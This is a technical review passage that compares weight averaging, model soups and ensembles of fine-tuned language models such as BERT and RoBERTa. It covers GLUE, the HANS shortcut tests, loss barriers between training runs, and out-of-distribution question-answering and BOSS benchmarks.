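Two studies from 2022 reached different conclusions about whether SWA helps language models. In *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, Kaddour, Silva and colleagues (2022) found almost no benefit. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer encoder similar to BERT, on eight GLUE tasks, and trained a T5-based question-answering model on two more datasets. They did not change the learning-rate schedule, averaged the weights once per epoch, and used validation data to choose when to start averaging. By their count, SWA improved performance on one of the ten tasks and reduced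 it on four.

Lu, Kobyzev and colleagues (2022) changed the averaging procedure in *Improving Generalization of Pre-trained Language Models via Stochastic Weight Averaging*. They kept the learning rate constant during the averaging phase and saved checkpoints after a set number of steps instead of once per epoch. For most tasks, they also started averaging halfway through training and averaged more checkpoints. This raised the mean GLUE test score of DistilRoBERTa, a compressed model with six layers, from 81.3 to 82.2. The best of three methods that train the small model to imitate a larger one scored slightly lower, at 81.9.

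The table gives the change from ordinary fine-tuning on the seven tasks that both studies used. It includes SAM, which optimizes directly for flat regions, because both studies also tested it. The ± figures are standard errors over random seeds.

| Task | SWA, Kaddour and colleagues | SWA, Lu and colleagues | SAM, Kaddour and colleagues | SAM, Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | +0.09 ± 0.08 | +0.4 | +1.57 ± 1.20 | −5.8 |
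| MRPC | +0.08 ± 0.49 | +1.9 | +0.73 ± 0.43 | +1.2 |
| RTE | −0.23 ± 0.20 | +1.4 | +0.70 ± 0.65 | +1.4 |
| SST-2 | −0.30 ± 0.27 | +0.4 | −0.23 ± 0.40 | +0.8 |
| QNLI | −0.08 ± 0.11 | +1.0 | +0.09 ± 0.01 | −0.8 |
| QQP | +0.01 ± 0.06 | +0.4 | +0.08 ± 0.07 | +0.2 |
| MNLI | +0.08 ± 0.11 | +0.8 | +0.39 ± 0.02 | +0.3 |
| Mean | −0.05 | +0.9 | +0.48 | −0.4 |

Lu and colleagues give no standard errors for these scores, so it is hard to say how much of the gain would remain with a different seed. More than half of it comes from MRPC and RTE, which have little training data. The gains on QNLI and MNLI are more convincing because Kaddour and colleagues' baseline scores on those two tasks had standard errors below 0.1, although a smaller model might vary more. All seven changes are also positive, which would be unlikely if SWA had no effect.

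The studies differ in model size as well as averaging recipe. Kaddour and colleagues also scored their models on GLUE's development sets, while Lu and colleagues used the test sets. Their findings on SAM conflict too, mainly because of CoLA, and the difference in averaging recipe cannot explain that conflict.

Lu and colleagues' question-answering results suggest that model size matters. They used SQuAD, where a model finds the answer to a question in a passage, and SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions the passage does not answer.

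| Model | SQuAD v1 exact match | SQuAD v1 F1 | SQuAD v2 exact match | SQuAD v2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa | 80.5 | 87.8 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| DistilRoBERTa with SWA | 81.1 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.9 | 92.0 | 79.8 | 83.2 |
| RoBERTa-base with SWA | 86.1 | 92.2 | 80.1 | 83.4 |

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, SWA added 0.4 to 0.6 points for DistilRoBERTa but only 0.2 to 0.3 for RoBERTa-base, the model that Kaddour and colleagues used on GLUE. The two studies therefore agree more closely than their headline results suggest. Lu and colleagues did not test larger models.

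### Why the learning rate could matter

Kaddour and colleagues found that SWA hardly changed the model. On QNLI validation data, the outputs of the averaged and ordinary models had a cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, compared with 0.953 for SAM. Because the averaged model makes nearly the same predictions as the ordinary one, it cannot perform much better.

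A simplified calculation shows how the learning rate could produce this result. Suppose the loss near its minimum is a parabola with curvature h, and the training gradients have random noise of variance s². At a small constant learning rate η, the weight keeps moving around the minimum with a variance of about ηs²/(2h), which adds about ηs²/4 to the loss. Averaging n widely spaced checkpoints divides this excess loss by n, as does training for long enough at a learning rate of η/n. If the schedule has already lowered the rate to near zero, the last checkpoints are almost identical, so averaging them reduces the loss very little.

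This would explain why averaging on an unchanged schedule did so little, but not why Lu and colleagues' averaged models beat ordinary fine-tuning, because in the calculation, averaging at a constant learning rate only matches what a lower rate would achieve. Lu and colleagues attribute the improvement to flatter solutions. On MRPC, SWA reduced the largest curvature of the loss from 60.2 to 1.2. But *Train Flat, Then Compress* (2022) also found flatter solutions with SWA on BERT-base, using a learning rate that started high and fell to zero, so flatness does not require a constant rate. The image results also give reason to doubt that flatness alone improves accuracy.

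No experiment in either study isolates the change that mattered. Lu and colleagues found that constant learning rates did better than cyclical ones on SST-2 and MRPC, but Kaddour and colleagues had used neither on GLUE. They tried a constant rate at the end of training only on an image network, where it made SWA 0.66 points worse.

Research on pre-training larger models supports the importance of the learning rate. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) describes checkpoint averaging as an alternative to lowering the rate late in training. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) cites earlier work in which averaging helped more at high learning rates and with widely spaced checkpoints. Fine-tuning runs are much shorter, so their checkpoints have less time to move apart.

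Checkpoints from larger fine-tuned models can still differ considerably. In Chang and colleagues' runs, the median difference between the best and worst checkpoint was 3.5 points. Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on about 300 separate validation examples did not reliably find the better ones. In the mathematics runs, the chosen checkpoint was only 0.01 points better than the final one, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35. Averaging the checkpoints would avoid the choice, but Chang and colleagues did not test it.

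## Natural language inference models tested on HANS

The GLUE experiments tested models only on text like their training data. HANS, a challenge set for natural language inference, consists of sentence pairs for which common shortcuts give the wrong answer. The image results suggest that averaging would work poorly on HANS if every run has learned the same shortcut.

A natural language inference model classifies whether a premise implies a hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The usual training set is MNLI, which has about 393,000 premise-hypothesis pairs from several genres of English. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me".

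McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS to expose three shortcuts that MNLI encourages. They also counted how many MNLI training pairs agree with each shortcut and how many contradict it.

| Shortcut | Accepts any hypothesis that | Example it gets wrong | Pairs for | Pairs against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
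| Subsequence | is an unbroken string of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

A model that relies on lexical overlap correctly labels 89% of the MNLI pairs to which the shortcut applies. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn a separate rule for negation and keep the shortcut, so even training on the exceptions does little to weaken it.

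HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. For each shortcut, half the pairs are entailments and half are not. HANS does not distinguish contradiction from neutral, so researchers count both predictions as "non-entailment". A model that always predicts "entailment" scores 50% overall but 0% on the non-entailment pairs, so accuracy on those pairs is the clearer measure of whether a model uses the shortcuts.

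### A hundred runs of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the classification head's random starting weights and the order of the training examples. The HANS rows below cover only non-entailment pairs.

| Test pairs | Lowest run (%) | Highest run (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 |
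| HANS, lexical overlap | 5 | 55 | 28 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| – passive sentences | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| HANS, subsequence | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| HANS, constituent | 3 | 24 | 13 |

Across runs, scores varied by 1.2 points on MNLI and by 50 points on the lexical-overlap pairs in HANS. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, models from some runs always predicted entailment (for example, that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor"), while models from other runs rejected about two-thirds of such pairs. Each HANS category has 5,000 non-entailment pairs, so the choice of test examples explains very little of this spread.

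Differences between seeds are usually much smaller on in-distribution data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 runs of BERT-base on MRPC, the GLUE paraphrase task. The runs' measured error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of their true error rates was 0.21 points.

Standard validation scores do not help much in choosing a run that will do well on HANS. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) found little correlation between these scores and performance on HANS. Choosing models by their accuracy on 80% of HANS raised the mean accuracy on the other 20%, but this requires labelled examples from the shifted distribution.

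Ensembling can remove errors that differ between runs, but a majority vote keeps the most common answer, which on HANS is often wrong. A vote gets a pair right only if at least half the runs do, so its accuracy cannot exceed twice the runs' mean accuracy. For these 100 runs, the limit is about 56% on lexical overlap, 26% on constituents, 10% on subsequences and 2% on passives.

A majority vote could also do much worse than the average run. If a random 72% of the runs failed on each lexical-overlap pair, the vote would get almost every pair wrong. An ensemble that averages probabilities can exceed the limits above only if the correct runs are more confident than the incorrect ones. Much of the error on HANS is therefore bias, which averaging does not reduce.

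### Two groups of runs

Juneja and colleagues studied the weights of the same 100 models and found that loss barriers divide them into two groups. They measured the barriers in two ways. Barrier height is the quantity B defined earlier. The convexity gap is the largest barrier height on any part of the line between two models:

CG(θ_A, θ_B) = max over γ, β from 0 to 1 of B(γθ_A + (1−γ)θ_B, βθ_A + (1−β)θ_B).

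The convexity gap can detect a rise in loss that barrier height does not. Suppose two models each have a loss of 0.50. Along the line between them, the loss falls to 0.30 a quarter of the way, rises to 0.45 at the midpoint, falls to 0.30 again and returns to 0.50. The loss never exceeds 0.50, so the barrier height is 0. But the loss at the midpoint is 0.15 higher than at the two low points, so the convexity gap is 0.15.

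For each pair of models, the researchers estimated the MNLI validation loss at intervals of one-tenth along the line between them, using 512 examples. They divided the models into groups of 88 and 12 with spectral clustering, which turns the pairwise gaps into coordinates that place well-connected models close together. The procedure used no HANS data.

They repeated the analysis on 100 BERT models trained on QQP, a set of question pairs that people labelled as duplicates or not, and on 48 trained on CoLA. They tested the QQP models on PAWS-QQP, which contains questions with rearranged words. The shifted test for CoLA uses sentences from linguistics papers that did not contribute to the training set. The table gives each group's mean, with the standard deviation in brackets.

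| Training set | Test set and score | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI, accuracy (%) | 84.4 (0.2) | 83.9 (0.2) |
| MNLI | HANS lexical overlap, accuracy (%) | 30.1 (11.0) | 9.6 (3.3) |
| QQP | QQP, F1 × 100 | 87.9 (0.1) | 87.2 (0.2) |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP, F1 × 100 | 43.6 (0.5) | 42.4 (0.4) |
| CoLA | same sources, Matthews correlation × 100 | 60.1 (1.7) | 60.0 (one model) |
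| CoLA | other sources, Matthews correlation × 100 | 53.7 (1.5) | 57.6 (one model) |

All 12 models in the smaller MNLI group scored below about 16% on the lexical-overlap pairs. Scores in the larger group vary widely, so membership of that group predicts a model's score less well. The means and standard deviations imply that group membership accounts for only about 30% of the variance in HANS lexical-overlap accuracy.

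Juneja and colleagues also measured how much closer each model was to the centre of one group than to the centre of the other. This difference had a correlation of −0.65 with lexical-overlap accuracy when they estimated the loss from 256 examples, and a stronger one with the full 512. With barrier height in place of the convexity gap, the correlation was −0.49. Sharpness, the opposite of flatness, was a much weaker predictor than the clusters. Plain distance between the models' weights also separated the groups well.

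One group might simply contain better models than the other. Juneja and colleagues argue against this because the MNLI groups overlap less on HANS than on MNLI, but the difference in overlap is small. The best model in the smaller group is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger group's mean on HANS and 1.0 below it on MNLI. The group means are further apart on MNLI (2.5 standard deviations) than on HANS (1.9). For the QQP models, the group means differ by 7 standard deviations in distribution and by 2.4 on PAWS. However, the in-distribution scores and the loss barriers come from the same validation sets, which may exaggerate their agreement.

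The constituent pairs provide better evidence. Models in the smaller group tend to score higher on them, though no run got more than 24% of the non-entailment pairs right. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the smaller group treats a sentence as an unordered set of words, while the larger group uses grammatical structure and therefore relies on a grammatical shortcut.

The CoLA result depends on one of the 48 models, which accounted for all the substantial barriers and also had the best score on the other sources. If the two facts were unrelated, the disconnected model would score best by chance about 2% of the time. Those runs apparently all started with the same classification head, so a different order of training examples may be enough to create a barrier.

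The disconnected models do not seem to be at different stages of the same training path. On QQP, models near the boundary between groups sometimes moved towards the larger group late in training, but those near the centre of the smaller group moved further into it. However, these runs lasted only three epochs, and *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) notes that training BERT on MNLI for more than 10 epochs significantly improves its HANS accuracy.

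A second method supports the division into groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) examined the same BERT models by stitching them together, so that the early layers of one model feed the later layers of another. Using only MNLI data, both stitching and a comparison of the models' internal representations distinguished models that do well on lexical overlap from those that do badly.

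### Averaging within and across the groups

Juneja and colleagues took the five models that did best on the lexical-overlap pairs and the five that did worst, and interpolated between them. Between two of the worst models, the HANS loss fell well below the loss at either end. Between two of the best, the HANS loss fell only slightly, although the MNLI loss fell more than it did between the worst models.

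The lower HANS loss did not consistently come with higher accuracy. A model's loss can fall because it becomes less confident in a wrong answer. If the probability of the correct label rises from 1% to 30%, the loss on that example falls from 4.6 to 1.2, but the answer is still wrong. Averaging models that share the lexical-overlap shortcut can therefore improve calibration on HANS without improving accuracy much.

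Along paths between a good and a bad model, MNLI loss rose to a peak, and MNLI accuracy fell where the loss was high. HANS loss had no matching peak. Juneja and colleagues show HANS accuracy along these paths only as curves and report no reliable gain. Averaging models across the groups therefore risks lowering in-distribution accuracy without a dependable benefit under distribution shift.

Averaging randomly chosen runs often carries this risk. With groups of 88 and 12 models, about 21% of pairs and nearly half of all sets of five include models from both groups. Juneja and colleagues suggest that such barriers could explain why weight averaging works less well for text classifiers than for image classifiers, although the failed GLUE soups also mixed very different learning rates.

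A greedy soup might avoid the problem. It would start with the most accurate model, which would come from the larger group because no model in the smaller group scored above about 84.2% on MNLI. The validation check would then tend to reject models on the other side of a barrier. This would protect MNLI accuracy, but it would not select the models in the larger group that do best on HANS.

Rearranging hidden units is unlikely to help, because Juneja and colleagues applied the matching method from *Git Re-Basin* within each attention head and found that the units were already aligned. Training the head first with the rest of the network frozen, however, greatly reduced the convexity gaps and removed the clear division into groups, though HANS accuracy changed only slightly. As with the image models on OfficeHome, a shared head makes weight averaging safer but reduces the gain from ensembling.

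### Do ensembles and averages remove shortcuts?

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, tested weight averaging on shortcuts they created. They added special marker words to part of SST-2, the film-review dataset, and made the labels of those reviews depend on the markers. In one version, the order of two markers determined the label. In another, the label depended on which marker appeared alongside a third. They trained each BERT-base model until it followed its shortcut more than 95% of the time.

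When two models had learned different shortcuts, the model halfway between them lost both but still classified ordinary reviews well. An average of six models with different shortcuts followed each shortcut at about chance level and was significantly more accurate on ordinary reviews than the individual models. A single model trained on all six datasets together kept more of the shortcuts than the average did.

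The result changed when the two models shared one shortcut and each had another of its own. Averaging removed the separate shortcuts but kept the shared one, which the averaged model followed slightly less often. Lin and colleagues' analysis of image models suggested that weight averaging might strengthen a shared shortcut. This experiment could hardly have detected that, because the models already followed the shortcut almost all the time before averaging.

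BERT models mostly share the HANS shortcuts because they learn them from the same MNLI data. Direct tests of ensembles give mixed results. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained RoBERTa-large on four inference datasets, including MNLI and Adversarial NLI. They compared a single model with an ensemble of three RoBERTa models and with an ensemble of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. Their HANS scores include the entailment pairs.

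| Model | HANS (%) | Adversarial NLI (%) | MNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RoBERTa-large | 79.6 | 55.5 | 90.4 |
| Three RoBERTa-large | 77.5 | 55.7 | 90.6 |
| BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, all large | 80.1 | 54.8 | 90.2 |

Neither ensemble scored much differently from the single RoBERTa model on MNLI or Adversarial NLI. On HANS, the ensemble of three RoBERTa models scored 2.1 points below the single model, and the mixed ensemble scored 0.5 points above it. Neither difference is reliable, because there was only one ensemble of each kind and HANS scores vary so much between seeds. The results show that three models are not enough to produce a clear gain.

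Ensembling worked better when Liu and colleagues trained the members to avoid different shortcuts. They started with three weak models, one using only word overlap, one only the hypothesis and one only sentence length. For each weak model, they trained a BERT-base model on MNLI and weighted every training pair by 1−b, where b is the probability the weak model assigned to the correct label, so pairs that the shortcut solves had little weight. The three BERT models scored 69.2%, 65.7% and 56.9% on HANS, compared with 63.8% for ordinary training. Their ensemble scored 72.5%, and its MNLI accuracy was 84.5%, a point above the ordinary model's.

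Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from the model that avoided word overlap, but the ensemble added another 3.3 points. This fits the image results, in which averaging removed errors that the models did not share.

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) gives further evidence that separate runs share weaknesses. The researchers paid people to write hypotheses that a model would misclassify, and had other people check the labels. In the second and third rounds, the target was a set of RoBERTa models trained with different seeds. The system picked one at random for each attempt so that writers could not exploit one model's quirks.

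The models used in the two rounds scored 19.3% and 20.4% on their own round's test pairs, where guessing would score 33%. If each pair had exploited a weakness in only one seed, the other seeds would have answered most of them correctly. Nie and colleagues conclude that the writers had found weaknesses common to the whole class of models. BERT, which the writers were not trying to fool in those rounds, scored about 29% on each when trained on two standard inference datasets. The researchers did not average the models' outputs, so this is indirect evidence about ensembles, but it suggests adding more seeds would help little.

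### Training against a shortcut

Some research on HANS uses "ensemble" in a different sense. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), the researchers train the main model together with a fixed model that knows only the shortcut. One version, a product of experts, adds the two models' log-probabilities during training:

combined prediction = softmax(log p + log b),

where p is the main model's prediction and b is the shortcut model's. When the shortcut model already gives the right answer, the combined loss is low and the main model learns little from the example. It learns most from examples that the shortcut gets wrong. The researchers then use the main model alone for testing.

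*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) applies this method with TinyBERT, a small network that learns the shortcuts without anyone specifying them. Over six runs, the BERT-base main model averaged 74.6% on the non-entailment lexical-overlap pairs, 35.7% on subsequences and 53.5% on constituents. In every category, this average is higher than both the best of McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 runs and the upper limit for a vote among those runs.

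The method lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.9% to 81.2%, and accuracy on the real entailments with lexical overlap from 99.5% to 71.9%. Part of the gain therefore comes from answering "non-entailment" more often. Still, changing what each model learns improved results on HANS far more than combining ordinary RoBERTa models did.

### RoBERTa and newer models

The two groups may be a feature of BERT more than of language models in general. Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI analysis with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but more pre-training. RoBERTa did much better on lexical overlap, and its runs did not form clear groups. The barriers between RoBERTa runs were still about as large as those between BERT runs, so a lack of groups does not mean that the weights are safe to average.

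Stronger models also rely less on the shortcuts. Liu and colleagues tested models trained only on MNLI and found that overall HANS accuracy rose from 63.8% for BERT-base to 72.0% for RoBERTa-base and 80.0% for RoBERTa-large. If RoBERTa-large gets nearly all the entailments right, it must get about 60% of the non-entailments right. At that accuracy, the limit on a majority vote no longer rules out a large gain, but the ensemble of three RoBERTa models did not achieve one.

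Researchers still use HANS to study larger models. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) fine-tunes Llama-2-7B on MNLI and uses HANS to measure how much the model relies on the shortcuts. Like BERT, the model has a classification head, so separate runs could diverge in a similar way if their heads start from different random weights.

More recent evidence on barriers is encouraging but indirect. *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) compares adapters trained on English with adapters trained on other languages. It finds no barrier between them for natural language inference or question answering, but finds one for mathematics. The result does not show whether runs with different seeds would still divide into groups by their use of the HANS shortcuts, because the adapters differ in language and the inference tests use ordinary translated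 pairs.

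## Question answering and classification models tested on other datasets

In everyday use, models are more likely to be given ordinary text from a new source, such as news articles after training on Wikipedia, than sentences like those in HANS. According to the theory from image classification, averaging should do better on such shifts.

Two large studies, from 2022 and 2023, measured how fine-tuned language models perform on text from new sources, but neither tested a model soup or an ensemble of separate runs. The direct evidence here comes from two question answering results, one for an ensemble from 2018 and one for a set of averaged adapters from 2021.

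### Measuring effective robustness

Accuracy on one dataset usually predicts accuracy on another. When researchers plot many models by in-distribution and OOD accuracy, the points tend to fall along a line. Effective robustness is a model's vertical distance from that line. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, write it as

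ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f)),

where acc_in(f) and acc_out(f) are the in-distribution and OOD accuracies of model f, and β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for an in-distribution accuracy of x. The points fit a straight line best on a logit scale, which replaces each accuracy p with log(p/(1−p)). On this scale, a rise from 90% to 91% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%.

Suppose that two ordinary fine-tuned models score 80% and 90% in distribution, and 60% and 75% on a shifted dataset. The in-distribution logits are 1.386 and 2.197, and the OOD logits are 0.405 and 1.099. The line through these two points is

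logit(OOD) = 0.855 × logit(ID) − 0.779.

A real fit would use many more models. A third model scores 85% in distribution, a logit of 1.735. The line predicts an OOD logit of 0.703, or 66.9%. If the model scores 72% OOD, its effective robustness is 5.1 points. The model that scores 90% in distribution is still more accurate on both datasets, so effective robustness alone is not a reason to prefer the third model.

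A larger gain under shift does not by itself prove that averaging makes a model more robust. If a soup raises the 90% model to 91% in distribution, the same line predicts that its OOD accuracy will rise from 75% to 76.8%. A soup that followed the line would therefore gain nearly twice as much OOD as in distribution, with no effective robustness. A soup that removed one error in ten on both datasets would score 91% in distribution and 77.5% OOD, only 0.7 points above the line.

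The image soups pass this test. Wortsman and colleagues built a greedy soup from CLIP models that gained 0.65 points on ImageNet and 2.92 points under distribution shift. A line would need a slope of about 2.8 on the logit scale to account for both gains, more than three times the slope in the example.

These lines may arise because models make similar predictions. Andreassen and colleagues cite a proof that models with similar enough predictions must fall close to a line, unless the shift is very large. Averaging runs that already agree would therefore probably produce another model on the line.

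### Over 350 question answering models

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied this method to over 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. The reference dataset was SQuAD, whose questions are about Wikipedia passages. Every model except those used zero-shot learned the task from SQuAD examples. The score was F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

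The researchers then tested the models on 15 other datasets. Four belong to SquadShifts, a set of SQuAD-style questions about new Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. The other 11 include English exams from China, film plots, trivia and medical articles.

| How researchers adapted the model | Position under shift |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning with a new head that marks the answer in the passage | defines the line |
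| The same, with 16 to 1,024 examples | close to the line |
| Adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning, which train few weights | no clear difference from training all the weights |
| RXF and FreeLB, which use adversarial training to improve generalisation | on the line |
| Fine-tuning the model to write the answer as text | above the line, most clearly with few examples |
| Zero-shot use, or one to four examples in the prompt | well above the line |

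Architecture made no difference to robustness, and model size made little. The models above the line were not necessarily the most accurate under distribution shift. The best fine-tuned model and the best model that learned from examples in its prompt (in-context learning) scored about the same on the 15 datasets, but the fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD.

The methods Awadalla and colleagues describe do not include weight averaging or ensembling, but their study provides a standard for judging whether averaging adds robustness. An averaged model has to score higher on other datasets than a single model with the same SQuAD score would. Lu and colleagues' checkpoint averages, for example, gained 0.2 to 0.6 points on SQuAD, which would predict some improvement on other datasets even without added robustness.

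Awadalla and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large six times with different data orders and initial head weights, and found negligible differences in average effective robustness. Picking the best of several runs would therefore help little on these question answering datasets, but an ensemble might still help, because runs with equal scores can get different questions wrong. BERT runs varied much more on HANS, differing by up to 50 points on one category.

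### Fine-tuning can remove robustness

For GPT models fine-tuned on a few SQuAD examples, effective robustness fell as the number of examples rose from 16 to 1,024, while SQuAD scores improved. Andreassen and colleagues saw something similar in image models, where effective robustness rose early in fine-tuning, peaked and then faded. By the end of fine-tuning, it had vanished on ImageNet-V2, though some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. None of the remedies they discuss kept effective robustness high in models with high in-distribution accuracy.

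In image classification, interpolating between the weights of CLIP and its fine-tuned version recovered robustness that fine-tuning had removed. The question answering results suggest that the same method may be worth trying with text generators.

However, a base model is not always more robust than a fine-tuned one. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (2022) tested BERT-base on natural language inference and sentiment analysis. Zero-shot BERT-base fell on or below the trend for BERT models fine-tuned with prompts. Prompt-based fine-tuning was more robust than ordinary fine-tuning only when training data was scarce, and the difference disappeared at about 1,000 examples for inference and 130 for sentiment.

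Awadalla and colleagues found a similar limit on SearchQA, which pairs *Jeopardy!* questions with search results. Zero-shot inference and in-context learning did not improve robustness there, except in GPT-J and OPT-175B, two of the larger generative models. Interpolation may therefore depend on a fairly capable base model, at least for harder distribution shifts.

### An ensemble on SquadShifts

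*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), which introduced SquadShifts, includes results for MARS, an ensemble from June 2018, before BERT. MARS gave exactly the right answer to 84.0% of SQuAD questions and 66.0% of the Reddit questions in SquadShifts (confidence interval 65.0% to 66.9%).

A logit fit through 12 of the top 13 systems predicts 66.6% on Reddit for a system with MARS's SQuAD score of 84.0%. The fit leaves out one XLNet model that scored only 43.1% on Reddit. MARS's Reddit score matches the prediction within the margin of error. The estimate is rough because all 12 systems scored at least 85.4% on SQuAD and some may be ensembles themselves.

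The three human answerers scored 80.1% to 80.7% and 81.0% on Reddit, about 6 to 8 points above the same line, so there was plenty of room for a more robust system. One ensemble of pre-BERT models is weak evidence about ensembles of fine-tuned language models, but it gives no sign that ensembling closes this gap.

### Averaged adapters on unseen question answering datasets

*Single-dataset Experts for Multi-dataset Question Answering* (2021) tested weight averaging on datasets from MRQA, a question answering collection that also supplied most of the shifts in Awadalla and colleagues' study. Its method, MADE, trains one adapter per source dataset on top of a shared network. For a dataset with no training examples, the researchers average the adapters' weights.

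The averaged model did better on average across the unseen datasets than either of two models trained on all the source datasets together. Averaging separately trained adapters worked poorly, possibly because their weights were too far apart.

Averaging explains only part of the gain. The shared training also helped, since each MADE adapter generalised better on its own than the corresponding separately trained adapter. The average has higher OOD performance than the multi-dataset models, but this comparison does not show whether it lies above the line, which would require a trend fitted to other models trained on the same sources.

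WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, also includes two text tasks: Amazon, which tests sentiment classifiers on reviewers absent from the training data, and CivilComments, which tests toxicity classifiers on comments about different demographic groups. Wortsman and colleagues found that soups work on WILDS tasks, but they list those tasks separately from text classification, for which they used GLUE, so their WILDS result is not evidence that soups help on Amazon or CivilComments.

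### Five tasks in BOSS

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) covers a wider range of tasks with BOSS, a benchmark of 20 datasets. Each of its five tasks has one training dataset and three shifted test sets. The researchers looked for test sets from different sources, with dissimilar text, on which a fine-tuned model did much worse. For toxicity, they rejected a dataset of forum posts because the model still scored over 80% on it. BOSS scores therefore overstate the accuracy a model would lose on a typical new source.

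The researchers compared plain fine-tuning with five methods, none of which is a model soup. The one called "model ensemble" is the training method from *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, not an average of several fine-tuned models.

The table shows four of the five methods. FreeLB trains on slightly altered inputs, label smoothing softens the training labels, and focal loss gives more weight to difficult examples. Each cell gives the in-distribution score, then the mean over the three shifted test sets, using scores from the June 2023 preprint.

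| Task, with training set → test sets | Plain | FreeLB | Label smoothing | Focal loss | Shortcut ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: Amazon → DynaSent, SemEval, SST | 90.9 / 57.5 | 91.4 / 57.5 | 90.2 / 56.6 | 91.0 / 57.7 | 50.7 / 53.4 |
| Toxicity: Civil Comments → AdvCivil, Implicit Hate, ToxiGen | 87.2 / 63.4 | 85.6 / 64.6 | 86.7 / 62.8 | 87.1 / 62.6 | 83.0 / 57.8 |
| Inference: MNLI → ANLI, ContractNLI, WANLI | 89.4 / 45.5 | 89.8 / 46.9 | 89.7 / 46.2 | 89.2 / 46.4 | 77.7 / 23.6 |
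| Entity recognition: Few-NERD → CoNLL, E-NER, WNUT | 79.9 / 54.2 | 80.1 / 55.1 | 79.7 / 54.7 | 79.3 / 52.3 | – |
| Question answering: SQuAD → AdvQA, NewsQA, SearchQA | 93.1 / 50.8 | 93.5 / 51.9 | 93.3 / 49.8 | 93.0 / 50.2 | – |

The fifth method, EDA, makes extra training examples by editing existing ones. It lowered the mean scores on the shifted datasets to 56.7 for sentiment and 42.4 for inference. Its toxicity scores match plain fine-tuning exactly on all four datasets, probably because of a copying error.

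The shortcut ensemble did worse than plain fine-tuning on 11 of the 12 datasets where Yuan and colleagues tested it. In sentiment analysis, it lost 40 points on the training distribution itself, which looks more like a failure to learn the task than a tradeoff for robustness. This result doesn't show how an ordinary ensemble would perform.

### Are the BOSS gains above the line?

FreeLB did best overall, gaining about one point under shift on four of the five tasks. Yuan and colleagues also found that the relationship between in-distribution and OOD scores is not always a single rising line as models get larger or train for longer, which helps to interpret these gains.

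In question answering, OOD scores rise slowly at first and then steeply once SQuAD scores are high. FreeLB gained 0.4 points on SQuAD and 1.1 points OOD. A slope of about 0.73 on the logit scale would explain the whole OOD gain, so FreeLB is probably on the trend line relating SQuAD and OOD scores. This agrees with Awadalla and colleagues' result for FreeLB, although the raw scores in BOSS make the method look mildly helpful.

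For toxicity, the gain comes entirely from AdvCivil, which adds typos and distracting sentences to comments. FreeLB raised accuracy on AdvCivil from 57.5% to 63.6%, but lowered it on the other two shifted sets and on Civil Comments. Across models, AdvCivil accuracy falls as Civil Comments accuracy rises, so FreeLB's gain on AdvCivil is expected given its lower accuracy on Civil Comments.

The toxicity baseline is also uncertain. Yuan and colleagues report scores for plain fine-tuning of 88.6% on Civil Comments and 50.7% on AdvCivil elsewhere in the preprint. This AdvCivil score differs from the main baseline by 6.8 points, which is more than FreeLB's gain. The two baselines may come from models of different sizes, since the text describes the model as T5-base but the main baseline matches the appendix scores for T5-large.

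In natural language inference, OOD accuracy follows a V-shaped trend, first falling as models improve on MNLI and then rising again. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts such as word overlap and only later improve at the real task. Measuring effective robustness from a single straight line would be misleading here, because the same improvement on MNLI could predict either a loss or a gain in OOD accuracy.

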